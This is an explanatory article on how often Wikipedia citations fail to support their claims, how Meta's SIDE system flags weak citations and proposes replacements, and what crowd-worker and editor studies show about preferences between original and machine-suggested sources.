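# AI-suggested and original citations for poorly supported claims: which people prefer, and what it says about trust

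## What a citation in an encyclopaedia must do, and how often it fails

Wikipedia is an online encyclopaedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. A reader usually does not know who wrote a given sentence, so the articles depend on citations, which point from a sentence to a book, newspaper report, journal article or web page where the reader can check it. Many of these citations are poor. In the 2020s researchers began to build software that flags weak citations and proposes other sources, most notably SIDE, a system from Meta AI. A few of them then showed people the original source and the proposed one and asked which they would use.

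A claim is the sentence or clause that a citation should support. The original citation is the source already in the article, which a human editor normally put there, and the suggested citation is the source that a machine proposes for the same claim.

### The verifiability rule

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, other people must be able to check that the information in an article comes from a reliable published source. Editors must provide an inline citation, attached to the particular passage, for quotations, for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and for contentious material about people who are living or recently dead. The editor who adds or restores material is responsible for showing that it is verifiable. Even a fact the editor is sure of must already have appeared in a reliable source.

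The source must also "directly support" the material, which means that it must state the information explicitly. An editor may not combine several sources to reach a new conclusion. The policy is much less strict about access, and allows a book held by only a few libraries or an article behind a paywall. "A reader can confirm it" therefore means only that some reader could, with effort and perhaps money.

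People easily confuse three separate properties of a cited claim: whether it is true, whether its source supports it, and whether that source is reliable. Suppose a Wikipedia article correctly says that an imaginary lighthouse was finished in 1874. An editor cites a university press history of the coast, which dates the tower only to "the 1870s". The book is reliable, but it does not support the claim, because nobody can confirm the year from it. Another editor replaces the book with an anonymous holiday blog that gives the year as 1874. The blog supports the claim but has no reputation for checking facts. Now suppose that the lighthouse was really finished in 1876 and that a respected newspaper once misprinted the date as 1874. An editor who cites the newspaper has a reliable source that supports a false claim.

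Editors can check whether a source supports a claim by reading the source, and they can judge its reliability by looking at its author, its publisher and how either is regarded in the field. They can judge whether the claim is true only indirectly, from that support and reliability. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* quotes a passage in which Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, points out that nobody can tell whether a claim is true just from the fact that it fails verification.

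A source can also become unreliable after it is cited, even if it supports the claim word for word. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) covers research that identified 1,181 Wikipedia citations to papers retracted before or after being cited. Editors had added just over half of the citations before the retraction, and the median time to correct these was 3.68 years.

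### How a citation comes to fail

Some citations never supported their claims, because the editor cited from memory or found a source on the right topic that lacked the detail in question. It is especially easy for a citation to support only part of a sentence, since most sentences contain several facts. *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* is a set of working notes from early 2026 on Wikimedia Phabricator, where the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, tracks its software projects. In it, a Foundation researcher breaks down a sentence saying that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it joined A&M Records in 1989. The researcher counts four parts: the signing, the year, A&M's status as a major label, and the band being among the first in its genre to sign to one. A source might easily support three of these and omit the fourth.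 The first fifty claims in the researcher's sample had an average of 4.5 parts.

How much a source can leave out and still support a claim is a matter of judgment. The same researcher checked a claim that future space missions may coat spacecraft walls with paint derived from radiation-resistant fungi. The cited article discussed such paints in the context of space travel, but the researcher found nothing in it about future missions and marked the claim as unsupported. A more lenient editor might have accepted the citation.

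Other citations worked once. The web page changes or vanishes, and the reader gets an error message, a redirect, or a newer text without the fact. Sometimes the link is too general: an editor cites the front page of a national statistics office for the population of one village, and the number is somewhere on the site, but the reader has to hunt for it. (The policy asks editors to give page numbers where possible, which deals with the same problem in books.)

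A citation can also fail because someone later changes the claim. Suppose an editor writes that a flood killed about 400 people and cites a report with that figure. A year later, somebody changes the number to 600 or inserts a new clause just before the citation marker. The citation now appears to support text that the editor who added it never saw.

These failures need different repairs, and a new source is the obvious one for only some of them. An archived copy can replace a dead link, and an editor who spots the altered death toll should probably restore the old figure. An experiment that offers people only two sources leaves out the editor's other options, such as rewriting or deleting the claim.

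Editors who notice a problem and can't fix it may leave a tag, a short note in the text that readers can see. "Citation needed", in use since 2006, marks a statement without a source. "Failed verification" marks a citation whose source does not support the claim. An editor should add "failed verification" only after opening the source, and only if the source still contains something useful on the topic. If the source has no bearing on the article, the editor should delete the citation and put "citation needed" in its place. An unreachable web page gets a "dead link" tag. Some of the worst mismatches are therefore tagged as missing citations, so a count of "failed verification" tags would understate how often citations fail.

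### How many claims lack support

In September 2025, more than 550,000 articles on English Wikipedia had at least one "citation needed" tag (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*). That is roughly one in thirteen of its about seven million articles. In February 2019, the number was above 350,000 (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019, *Citation Needed*).

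Neither figure is a failure rate. An article counts once however many tags it has, and only if somebody has noticed the gap. Redi and colleagues suspected that the tags missed many more cases. The increase could reflect a bigger encyclopaedia or more diligent tagging as much as worse sourcing. Uncited sentences are also not always a problem. In the English "featured" articles, which editors select as the best, Baigutanova and colleagues counted 682,361 sentences with a citation and 511,614 without one. Editors see no need for a marker on common knowledge, on the plot of a novel in the article about that novel, or on a sentence whose source appears elsewhere in the paragraph.

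Measuring how often existing citations fail requires reading the sources. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,485 English articles about notable people. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to split sentences into single facts and search for evidence for each one. The model checked facts in an article's lead, or introduction, against the body of the same article. It checked facts in body sentences against the sources cited there, if those were publicly accessible. For each fact, it could select up to three sentences of evidence before giving a score from −1 (fully refuted) through 0 (neither supported nor refuted) to 1 (fully supported). The researchers treated any score of 0 or below as unsupported. The data cover about 49,000 lead facts and 98,500 body facts.

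In the June 2025 preprint, 19.3% of lead facts had no support in the body, and 26.5% of body facts had none in their cited sources. Scores clustered around 1 and 0, so the typical failure was a source that lacked the fact, and outright contradiction was rare. The researchers could not trace 82% of lead facts to an external source because the body sentences that supported them had no citations of their own. That figure largely reflects where editors place citations, since many put one at the end of a paragraph to cover the whole paragraph.

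The 26.5% figure needs some care because the method biases it in both directions. Two features of the method inflate it. First, Walden and colleagues could examine only publicly accessible sources. If a sentence cites a printed biography and a web page, a fact found only in the biography would count as unsupported, although the policy allows the book. Second, the model was told to treat nothing as common knowledge. If a claim mentioned London as a city in England, the selected evidence had to establish even that.

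On the other hand, a fact with a score of 0.1 counted as supported, and facts were scored one at a time, while the policy applies to everything in the sentence. If every sentence contained four facts, and each fact failed independently 26.5% of the time, the chance that all four were supported would be 0.735⁴, or about 29%, so 71% of sentences would contain something unsupported. But facts don't fail independently, because a source on the wrong subject supports none of them. If they always failed together, the share would be 26.5%. The real share is presumably between 26.5% and 71%.

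Before handing the work to the model, three of the researchers judged 160 body facts from ten articles, with two people judging each fact. Their agreement on support was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With the model's scores added, it was 0.65, which is fair evidence that the model can stand in for a human annotator on this task. The scores also show that careful people, working from instructions they wrote themselves, often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Some of the disagreement when people compare two sources will come from this.

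The researchers studied only biographies because these tend to contain more plain, uncontroversial facts than other articles. The rate could well differ for articles on concepts or events.

Smaller checks give rougher estimates. The Foundation researcher who analysed the Soundgarden sentence also read the sources for 51 recently added citations, all from users with fewer than ten edits. About 30% of the sources fully supported the claim, 25% supported part of it and 25% did not support it. The rest were in other languages, behind paywalls or broken. These figures rest on one person's reading and cover only beginners' citations. A volunteer who had built a checking tool found a much lower share of unsupported claims in a separate sample, and the researcher agreed on Wikimedia Phabricator that the volunteer's rate was probably closer to that of Wikipedia as a whole. In the worst result, Wiki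 Education found that more than two-thirds of 178 articles failed verification, but these were all articles that Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, had already flagged.

Nobody has a reliable failure rate for the whole encyclopaedia. For facts in biographies with sources that anyone can open, the best estimate of the failure rate is about a quarter, which is high enough to make a tool that finds better sources worth having.

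### Whose choice counts

Readers, crowd workers or editors might judge such a machine's suggestions. Readers come to an article for information and seldom open its sources. Researchers pay crowd workers per task to make judgments online, and these workers may never have edited Wikipedia or even read much of it. Editors write the articles, know the sourcing rules to varying degrees, and can add a new citation. The main experiments on suggested citations tested crowd workers and editors but not ordinary readers, whom the citations are meant to serve.

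Press coverage can leave it unclear whether the people who saw SIDE's suggestions were Wikipedia readers or editors. Scientific American called them "a group of Wikipedia users", which could mean either.

The difference matters because editors and crowd workers bring different knowledge. When Redi and colleagues studied why sentences need citations, they relied on editors to decide whether a sentence needed one, because they thought this took an understanding of policy. They asked crowd workers only to pick the reason why a sentence needed a citation, once it was known to need one. An earlier study led by Kittur, which Redi and colleagues cite, found that crowd workers rated article quality much as Wikipedia's editors did once the workers had clear definitions and knew which features to look at. By that reasoning, a crowd worker may do well at deciding whether a passage contains a given fact,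 but less well at deciding whether Wikipedia should cite the website it comes from.

People's responses to a suggested citation can also reflect preference, trust or over-reliance. Preference is the choice a person makes between two sources when a researcher asks. Trust is the confidence a person states in an answer or source. Over-reliance is accepting a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, or without the checking the case requires. A crowd worker may prefer the suggested citation while trusting neither source very much. An editor who trusts the machine a good deal but opens every source before saving the edit is not over-relying on it.

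## How a machine flags a weak citation and proposes another

SIDE gives each source a verification score, which ranks sources by how likely they are to support a claim. A low score for the original citation flags it for an editor. If another web page scores higher, SIDE suggests that page as the citation. Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022) describe the design in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* and test it automatically before showing its suggestions to people. Newer methods have overtaken most of SIDE's parts, but the main experiments on what people prefer used its suggestions, so interpreting their results requires knowing which sources SIDE tends to favor and what it misses.

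### From a claim to a suggestion

SIDE treats the sentence or clause before a citation marker as the claim, but that text is often not enough to search with. To find a source for "He won it again two years later", you would need to know who won what. In a sample of 30 sentences, Petroni and colleagues found that about a third contained a pronoun or similar reference that a reader had to resolve before the claim made sense. The input therefore also includes the preceding sentences, the section title and the article title.

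SIDE then searches Sphere, a copy of part of the web from August 2019. Sphere holds 134 million pages, split into about 906 million passages of equal length. SIDE uses two search methods because each finds pages that the other misses.

One of SIDE's searches matches words, using a query that a language model writes from the claim and its context. The model was trained to produce the titles of pages that Wikipedia editors had cited, so in effect it predicts the title of the page needed. SIDE adds the article's title and the sentence before the citation to this query, then ranks passages with BM25, a standard formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. This search works well for unusual names but badly when the source states the fact in different words.

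The other search uses two neural networks. One turns the claim and its context into a vector, a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each passage. Training adjusts both networks so that the inner product of the two vectors is large when an editor cited the passage's page for that claim, and small otherwise. A passage about someone who "received a prison sentence" can then match a claim that the person "was jailed".

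Each search supplies 100 passages. The verification engine, a version of the language model BERT that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) for this task, takes the claim and one passage together as a single text. It can therefore compare them word by word, which is impossible when separate networks have already reduced each text to a vector. Its output is a score f(c, p) for claim c and passage p. The score of a whole document d is that of its best passage:

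S(c, d) = the largest f(c, p) among the passages p in d.

SIDE scores the original citation in the same way. If a candidate scores higher than the original, SIDE proposes that candidate; otherwise, it keeps the original.

Scoring a source by its best passage avoids penalising a long report that has one excellent paragraph. But a source might give a bridge's opening date near the top and its cost twenty paragraphs later. No single passage would then support a claim about both, so the source would get no credit for supporting the whole claim. Evidence is often spread out like this. In the Wikipedia biographies that Walden and colleagues studied, when a fact from the body of an article needed more than one sentence of evidence, those sentences were on average 8.7 sentences apart in the source.

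### What SIDE learned from

The training data consisted of about 3.8 million citations from English Wikipedia, each paired with the text of the cited page. For each claim, the verification engine was trained to score the page an editor had cited above the pages SIDE's own search had returned. The data did not show which passage of the cited page held the evidence, so training alternated between estimating the most likely passage and adjusting the model to fit that estimate, a method called expectation-maximisation.

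The training data contained no confirmed bad citations, because Petroni and colleagues used citations with a "failed verification" tag only for development and testing. In each training comparison, the page treated as worse was one that no editor had cited for that claim, even if it supported the claim well. Some of the cited pages, which were treated as better, must have been poor sources. The researchers knew that the signal was noisy but argued that it was still useful on average.

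SIDE therefore learned which pages editors tend to cite. Their choice depends largely on whether a page supports the claim, but editors also have favourite newspapers and cite whatever is easy to find. The system may learn something about reliability from these habits, but no step checks who published a page or whether the publisher has a reputation for accuracy. A blog that states a fact plainly could outscore a scholarly book review that states it in passing.

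SIDE also treats the claim as true. If an article repeats the newspaper's misprinted date for the imaginary lighthouse, a search for support will favour the page with the misprint over pages with the correct date. An editor who read several of these pages would notice the conflict, but SIDE has no step for reporting one. Petroni and colleagues suggest that a claim may be unverifiable if the system can't find any good source for it. They would have needed examples of sources that contradict Wikipedia to train a system to detect such claims directly, and Wikipedia doesn't record those.

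### What the automatic tests measured

One test checked whether SIDE could recover the source an editor had chosen, using 4,568 citations kept out of training. Word search alone ranked the original source first in 24.5% of cases, and neural search alone did so in 17.1%. Together, their 200 passages included the original source 85.1% of the time. After the verification engine reordered the passages, the original source ranked first in 48.3% of all cases, or about 57% of those where the searches had found it.

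The engine helped most with featured articles, where word search had ranked the original citation first only 15.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for other articles. Petroni and colleagues think popular subjects have many relevant pages that could rank first. With the engine, the two rates were almost equal, at 47.3% and 48.5%.

These figures measure agreement with editors. When SIDE ranks a different page first, that page may support the claim just as well, and the original source may not support the claim at all even when SIDE ranks it first. The test was also easier than real use because it used only citations whose pages were in Sphere. About 250,000 of the roughly 3.8 million citations collected, or one in fifteen, met that condition. For most claims, SIDE could not have found the editor's source and would have had to propose another.

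In a test closer to the job of flagging, the researchers mixed 730 citations that had a "failed verification" tag with 738 from featured articles, and ranked them all by verification score. Ideally, the tagged ones would all be at the bottom. When SIDE flagged enough citations to catch 15% of the tagged ones (its recall), about 90% of those it flagged had the tag (its precision). It caught about 110 of the 730 tagged citations, with about 12 false alarms, and missed the other 620.

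Half the citations in this test were bad, so flagging at random would have achieved 50% precision. The 90% precision would fall in an encyclopaedia where a smaller share of citations fail. If one in ten failed, the same cut-off applied to 1,000 citations would catch about 15 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 15 of the 900 good ones, for a precision of 50%.

The researchers compared SIDE with a crude method that ignored both the claim and the source and counted the parts of the web address, in effect the slashes. An address with nothing after the site's name leads to a front page, while one with four or five further parts usually leads to a particular article. Citations that editors had tagged as failing mostly had short addresses, such as a newspaper's home page, while those in featured articles mostly had long ones. A front page changes every day and supports almost no claim for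 long, so a short address is a good sign of a weak citation. Petroni and colleagues call the method "a remarkably solid baseline".

SIDE's success at flagging is less impressive because many of the bad citations in the test were easy to spot. The hard cases are articles on the right subject that lack one detail, and counting slashes doesn't help with those. The published result doesn't separate the easy cases from the hard ones.

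### Why a higher score is only a rank

An example in the preprint's appendix, about the far-right party Britain First, shows how a suggestion can win without supporting the claim. According to the Wikipedia article, the party's leader handed over to his deputy in November 2016 because he had received a two-month prison sentence for breaching a court order, although the deputy attributed his absence to family issues.

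The original citation, an investigation in the magazine Searchlight, scored 2.6. Its best passage says the leader had suddenly stood down in favour of his deputy, which confirms the handover but neither of the reasons for it. SIDE's suggestion, a Guardian report from 3 November 2016 about the deputy's conviction for abusing a Muslim woman, scored 9.97. The report calls her the deputy leader, and the passage SIDE selected doesn't mention a handover. The report seems to predate the handover, in which case it could not have confirmed it.

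Neither passage supports the full claim, and the suggested one is worse. An editor who followed the ranking would replace a partly useful source with an irrelevant one. SIDE outputs scores without reasons, but its input probably explains the ranking. The context it received included sentences about the same deputy's later conviction for the same kind of offence. The Guardian passage closely matches those sentences and repeats her name, party and position, but it doesn't mention the event that needed a source.

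Petroni and colleagues call both scores relatively low and take them as a sign that SIDE had not found enough evidence. Yet when they later chose weak citations to show to Wikipedia editors, they used scores below 0, so the original citation, at 2.6, would not have qualified. The scores have no fixed meaning. A score of 9.97 is not a probability, and it doesn't mean nearly four times as much support as 2.6. The engine was trained to rank pages for a single claim, so one page will come first even when all of them are useless.

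Flagging uses the score further beyond what it was trained for, because it compares the original citations of different claims. The researchers point out that this differs from ranking candidates for a single claim, and that it was unclear how well their training would suit it. The test with tagged citations suggests that flagging worked fairly well for the very lowest-scoring citations. The human comparisons relied on the same ranking, since crowd workers saw only claims for which SIDE's suggestion had outscored the original.

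### Better ranking since 2022

SIDE handled only English text, and its copy of the web was three years old when the preprint came out. Its method is still common: search widely, then reorder the results with a more careful model, known as a reranker. The reranker has changed most. *Rank1* (2025) introduced one that writes out a chain of reasoning before it judges each passage. It was trained on more than 600,000 examples from R1, a reasoning model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

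Walden and colleagues tested Rank1 on their biographies, where the task was to find the sentences in a cited source that support a given fact. BM25's top five sentences included 68.2% of the evidence, and the figure rose to 76.2% when Rank1 reordered BM25's top ten. ColBERTv2, a neural search method that writes no reasoning, reached 76.4% by itself, so the results give less clear support for the paper's conclusion that reasoning rerankers help. Rank1 did beat ColBERTv2, 73.0 to 70.0, on a measure that also rewards putting the best evidence highest, and it had a clearer lead in finding evidence for sentences in an article's introduction.

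*Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) finds that reasoning consistently made rerankers less accurate when they scored one passage at a time, especially in larger models. The models became less able to identify partly relevant passages. That would be a serious weakness in a citation checker, because sources often support only part of a sentence. Comparing several passages in a single chain of reasoning may work better. *ReasonRank* (2025) does this and runs 2 to 2.7 times as fast as Rank1, which writes a separate chain for each passage.

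Checking a single citation no longer requires a specially trained system. A prototype described on Wikimedia Phabricator extracts a claim from an article, fetches the source and uses a fairly small language model, with 770 million parameters, to judge whether the source supports the claim. After about 100 checks with a similar tool, the volunteer who built it reported on the same site their impression that general-purpose models usually do this well and that the most advanced ones are unnecessary.

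### How often AI systems' citations support their claims

A language model with web search can now do everything SIDE did. An editor can give it a claim, and it will search the live web, open pages, compare them with the claim and explain its choice. But most evaluations of such models test whether their citations support text the models wrote themselves, which is a slightly different task. In some ways that should be easier, because a model can fit its sentence to the source it has found, whereas a Wikipedia claim is already written. But a model writing a long answer has to keep track of dozens of sources, while an editor with one weak citation needs only one. The rates below are therefore a rough guide to how well such a model would suggest citations for Wikipedia.

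In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven models and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers in early 2025 were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

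Later models usually link to working, relevant pages, but those pages often don't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research assistants on 130 questions. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page confirmed the facts in the sentence only 39% to 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 77%, while GPT-5.4 scored 48%. A reader who clicked on a link and saw a relevant headline would often be wrongly reassured.

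These figures may be too harsh because the researchers, who work at the consultancy PwC, applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been intended to cover. They used a language model to make the judgments, after calibrating it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions.

More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 use its search tools only twice, 79% of its cited facts checked out. With up to ten uses, the figure was 46%, and with 150 it was 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell less, from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so the models were attaching the wrong facts to suitable pages.

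In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source research systems in which several language-model components pass text to one another, and checked each component's output against its own input. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. The other components made mistakes in 17% to 93%, although these included missing citations as well as invented facts. This is fairly good news for citation suggestion, since comparing one claim with one page is much more like summarising a single document than like writing a report.

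How strictly a judge defines support can matter more than which model wrote the text. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examines 4,649 citations that three open-weight (publicly downloadable) models made to real papers when answering unsolved biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the other 15.9%, the model cited the wrong paper. A judge who accepts partial support could therefore report a success rate of 84% for the same citations that a judge who requires full support would score at 37%.

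The measured rate of support also depends on which claims are counted. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 613 people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and on controlled tests. The citation right after a claim supported it for only 30% to 46% of all claims, but many claims had no citation there. Other links in the same answer, or pages the system had found but not cited, supported some of the other claims. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything the system had retrieved. Only 1% to 2% of citations had invented web addresses.

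Some results are much better. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports a study in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, lacked support in its sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Across the studies, the failure rate ranges from about one in twenty to well over half, depending on the system, the subject and what counts as support. The low end is lower than the roughly one in four that Walden and colleagues found for facts in Wikipedia biographies, but the studies used different tests, so nobody can yet say whether a machine's citations are better than an editor's.

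Models have become very good at quoting sources word for word. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measures how often they back clinical claims with such quotations. By its strictest method of pairing quotations with claims, the older GPT-4.1 mini gave a matching quotation for 34% of its claims, Claude Opus 5 for 98% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for all of them. A genuine quotation can still be irrelevant to the claim, as the Guardian passage was, but an editor can see exactly which words to check.

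Models still tend to mistake passing mentions of a topic for substantial discussion. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools 102 articles that contain the term "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. All three tools recognised the 18 articles that discuss it in depth, but they misclassified between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial discussion.

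The same study shows how much a machine's suggestions depend on what it can open. The researchers asked two AI coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, to find the 102 articles. Without a university library login, Codex found 42 and Claude Code found 15. With the login, they found 82 and 79. Wikipedia's policy accepts sources behind a paywall, but a tool that can't get past the paywall will suggest another source, whether or not that source is the best one for the claim.

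## What crowd workers chose when shown both sources without labels

In the largest test in which people judged SIDE's suggestions, Petroni and colleagues showed crowd workers a claim and two passages, one from the original citation and one from SIDE's suggestion, without telling them which was which. For over 60% of the claims, most workers thought SIDE's source gave better support. An earlier team ran a similar comparison with a simpler system. When its workers found only one of the two sources suitable, it was the original 62% of the time. The teams picked their claims differently, which probably explains most of the gap.

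### How SIDE's study worked

Petroni and colleagues started with the 4,568 citations they had kept out of training. The crowd workers saw only the 2,016 claims (44%) for which SIDE gave another page a higher verification score than the original. For the rest, SIDE would have kept the original, so there was no suggestion to judge. The test set left out every citation that editors had already tagged "failed verification".

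To keep the workload manageable, the researchers showed only the passage with the highest verification score from each source. They divided the original sources into overlapping passages, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one passage would appear whole in the next.

For each claim, five workers chose the source that better supported it, and the majority's choice became the result. They also rated whether a source had enough evidence for all, part or none of the claim. The preprint doesn't mention any way to call a tie or reject both sources, so a worker who saw two useless passages apparently still had to pick one.

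### Three different preference shares

The preprint gives three figures for how often workers preferred SIDE's suggestion, and they cover different groups of claims. Over all 2,016 claims, the share was just over 60%. For the tenth of citations that SIDE considered most likely to fail, it was 70%. For originals with "a very low verification score", it was above 80%. The text gives no cut-off for "very low", but this was presumably a smaller group than the weakest tenth. (The abstract also has a figure of "over 60% more preferences", which comes from the separate test with Wikipedia editors.)

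If SIDE's suggestion won 60% of the 2,016 comparisons overall, it won about 1,210, or just over a quarter of the 4,568 test citations. An editor who accepted every suggestion would have improved those citations and made about 800 others worse, in the workers' judgment. The ratio is better for the weakest tenth of citations, with seven improvements for every three mistakes.

Some original citations are very easy to improve on. Meta gives the example of a claim in the Wikipedia article on Joe Hipp, a boxer and member of the Blackfeet Tribe. The page cited for it mentioned neither Hipp nor boxing, so almost any article about him would have been better.

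Workers preferred SIDE's citation steadily more often as the original's verification score fell, and they also found less evidence in the low-scoring originals. If they had clicked at random, SIDE's share would have stayed near 50% at every score. This is good evidence that the scores carry some information about how well a source supports a claim, although the way the researchers chose the passages probably exaggerates the trend.

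Individual workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, an agreement measure on which chance scores 0, was only 0.2 for the preference question. With a split of about 60 to 40, two workers would agree on roughly 62% of claims, compared with 52% by chance. On how much evidence a source contained, kappa was 0.11 for originals and 0.09 for suggestions, barely better than chance. The three researchers who judged Wikipedia biographies for Walden and colleagues reached 0.54 on a similar scale, though the task is hard even for careful people.

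### What a single passage leaves out

Petroni and colleagues checked some of the evidence ratings themselves. They read 136 original sources in which the crowd workers had found no evidence, and only 41.3% of these really had none. Another 18.2% supported part of the claim. In 16.7%, a single passage supported all of it, and in 13.5% the full evidence was there but in several passages. For 7.1%, the evidence was outside the text that SIDE had collected, for example in a video or image, and the last 3.2% were behind a paywall. (These percentages correspond to whole numbers of sources out of 126 but not out of 136, so the stated total may be a slip.)

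Of the original sources that workers had judged to offer no support, 30.2% fully supported the claim. Much of this is because workers saw only one passage from each source. If a newspaper report gives a bridge's opening date and its cost in different places, a worker who sees one passage will find at most half the evidence. A tourist website that puts both facts in one sentence will look better, though an editor who read both pages might well keep the newspaper.

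The 16.7% with full evidence in one passage are harder to explain. Either SIDE picked the wrong passage to show, or the workers missed evidence they were shown, but the audit doesn't establish which.

Workers saw only one passage from each source, which probably put the original at a greater disadvantage than SIDE's suggestion. SIDE looks for a page with a passage that closely matches the claim, so its suggestion is almost bound to look good when workers see only that passage. The editor who added the original may have chosen it for the page as a whole.

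The selection of claims makes this worse. If SIDE's verification engine misses good evidence in an original source, the original gets a low score, which makes it more likely that another page will outscore it and that the claim will enter the study. The worker then sees the unhelpful passage SIDE picked from the original instead of the good one. Such mistakes would create some link between low scores and a preference for SIDE's suggestions even if the full sources were equally good.

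Selecting passages automatically could add noise, so the researchers ran a control study on more than 500 sources. Annotators compared the selected passage with a random one from the same source and preferred the selected one over 80% of the time. Agreement between annotators was again fairly low, with a kappa of 0.27.

This shows that SIDE chose passages better than chance, but a random passage from a long web page is a weak baseline. The control doesn't measure how often SIDE found evidence when the page contained it, and it can't detect evidence split between passages. The cases in which annotators preferred the random passage are also ambiguous. If people choose at random when neither passage helps, a 20% share for random passages could mean that 40% of the comparisons had no useful passage.

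If workers had read the full sources, the overall preference for SIDE's suggestions might not have held, though the preference at very low scores probably would have. At a 60% preference for SIDE, its lead would disappear if one in six of its wins went the other way. At 70%, it would take about two in seven, and at 80%, three in eight. The audit makes one in six seem quite possible. But many of SIDE's wins may have been over originals in which workers did see some evidence, and a worker who saw all the evidence in an original might still have preferred the suggestion. Some suggestions must also have had good evidence that workers never saw, and the researchers didn't audit those.

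### An earlier study in which the original usually won

Fetahu, Markert and colleagues (2016), in *Finding News Citations for Wikipedia*, built a system that looked for news articles to support Wikipedia claims. It took the text between one citation marker and the next, from a sentence to a paragraph long, and used a word search to pick 100 candidates from about 20 million news articles. A classifier then accepted or rejected each candidate based on how much the wording overlapped, whether the claim was central to the article, and how often Wikipedia cited that news outlet for similar subjects. This last feature was a rough measure of a source's standing, and SIDE has no separate step for that.

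About two-thirds of the accepted articles were the ones editors had cited. The researchers sent the others to crowd workers to find out whether they were mistakes or good alternatives. That produced 11,803 pairs, each with one suggested article and one original, for about 6,900 claims. All the claims came from the ten types of subject on which the system did best, such as football players and entertainers.

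Workers saw the claim and both articles in random order, without being told which was the original. They were asked which was "an appropriate citation for the statement" and could answer the first, the second, both, neither, or not enough information. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Their agreement was 64%. If that means two workers gave the same answer 64% of the time, it is considerably better than the roughly 62% in SIDE's study, because these workers had more answers to choose from and so were less likely to agree by chance.

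In 38.2% of pairs, the workers accepted both articles. They accepted only the original in 31.9%, only the suggestion in 19.4%, and neither in 10.5%. Overall, they considered the original suitable in 70.1% of pairs and the suggestion suitable in 57.6%.

Fetahu and colleagues treat this as a success, which it was for their purpose of finding out how many of the system's suggestions an editor could use. Counting the newly approved articles raised the system's precision from 67% to 86%. But the same judgments favour keeping the existing source over replacing it.

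| | SIDE (Petroni and colleagues) | News citations (Fetahu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,016 for which the suggestion outscored the original | About 6,900 with a news article as the original |
| What workers saw | One passage from each source | Two news articles |
| Question | Which source better supports the claim? | Which article is an appropriate citation? |
| Possible answers | One source or the other | First, second, both, neither, not enough information |
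| Judgments per pair | Five | Three |
| Result | Suggestion preferred for over 60% of claims | Original only 31.9%, suggestion only 19.4%, both 38.2%, neither 10.5% |

### Why the results point in opposite directions

SIDE's workers saw only claims whose original source SIDE had scored below another page. Fetahu and colleagues' system never compared its candidates with the original, so most of the originals in its pairs were good. The researchers had also removed some of the worst originals beforehand, which a suggested source would have beaten most easily. They discarded dead links and pages with fewer than 200 characters of text, which included many front pages, and this cut the 1.88 million news citations they had found in Wikipedia by 26%.

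The workers rejected the original in 3,529 pairs and accepted the suggestion in 65% of those, so even this older system usually offered something useful when the original was bad. In the 8,274 pairs where the original was suitable, the suggestion was also suitable only 54% of the time, and replacing the original would have done harm in the rest. A tool that recognises weak citations before suggesting replacements will therefore look much better in a test like this, even if it is no better at finding sources.

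Fetahu and colleagues' smaller second test had a similar result. They took 1,000 random claims with citations of every kind, including books and journals. Their system predicted that 368 of the claims needed a news source and found suggestions for only 78 of those, with 549 suggestions in total. Workers preferred the suggestion in 200 cases and the original in 116, and considered them equally good in 146. The researchers don't explain the other 87, which were probably cases where neither source was suitable.

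Under the same judging method, the suggestions had lost before but now won 63% of the comparisons that had a winner. The originals now included every kind of source, and workers can confirm a fact far more easily in a news article than in a book. But the result rests on only 78 claims, with an average of seven suggestions each, so a few claims with terrible originals could account for many of the 200 wins.

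Forcing workers to choose one source can't plausibly explain the whole reversal. Fetahu and colleagues' workers answered "both" or "neither" for 48.7% of the main set of pairs. If they had been forced to choose and had split those pairs evenly, the suggestion's share would have been about 44%. To reach 60%, it would have needed to win 83% of the pairs that workers had called equal. But a forced choice does hide how often workers consider the two sources equal, and some of SIDE's wins were probably over originals that were just as good.

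SIDE's study showed workers passages, while Fetahu and colleagues showed them whole articles, and this probably contributed too. A worker with a whole article can find evidence in two different places, which was impossible in SIDE's study. But few workers can have read the articles in full. Fetahu and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than two minutes on a page of five comparisons, so a worker could spend as little as 24 seconds per pair of articles on average.

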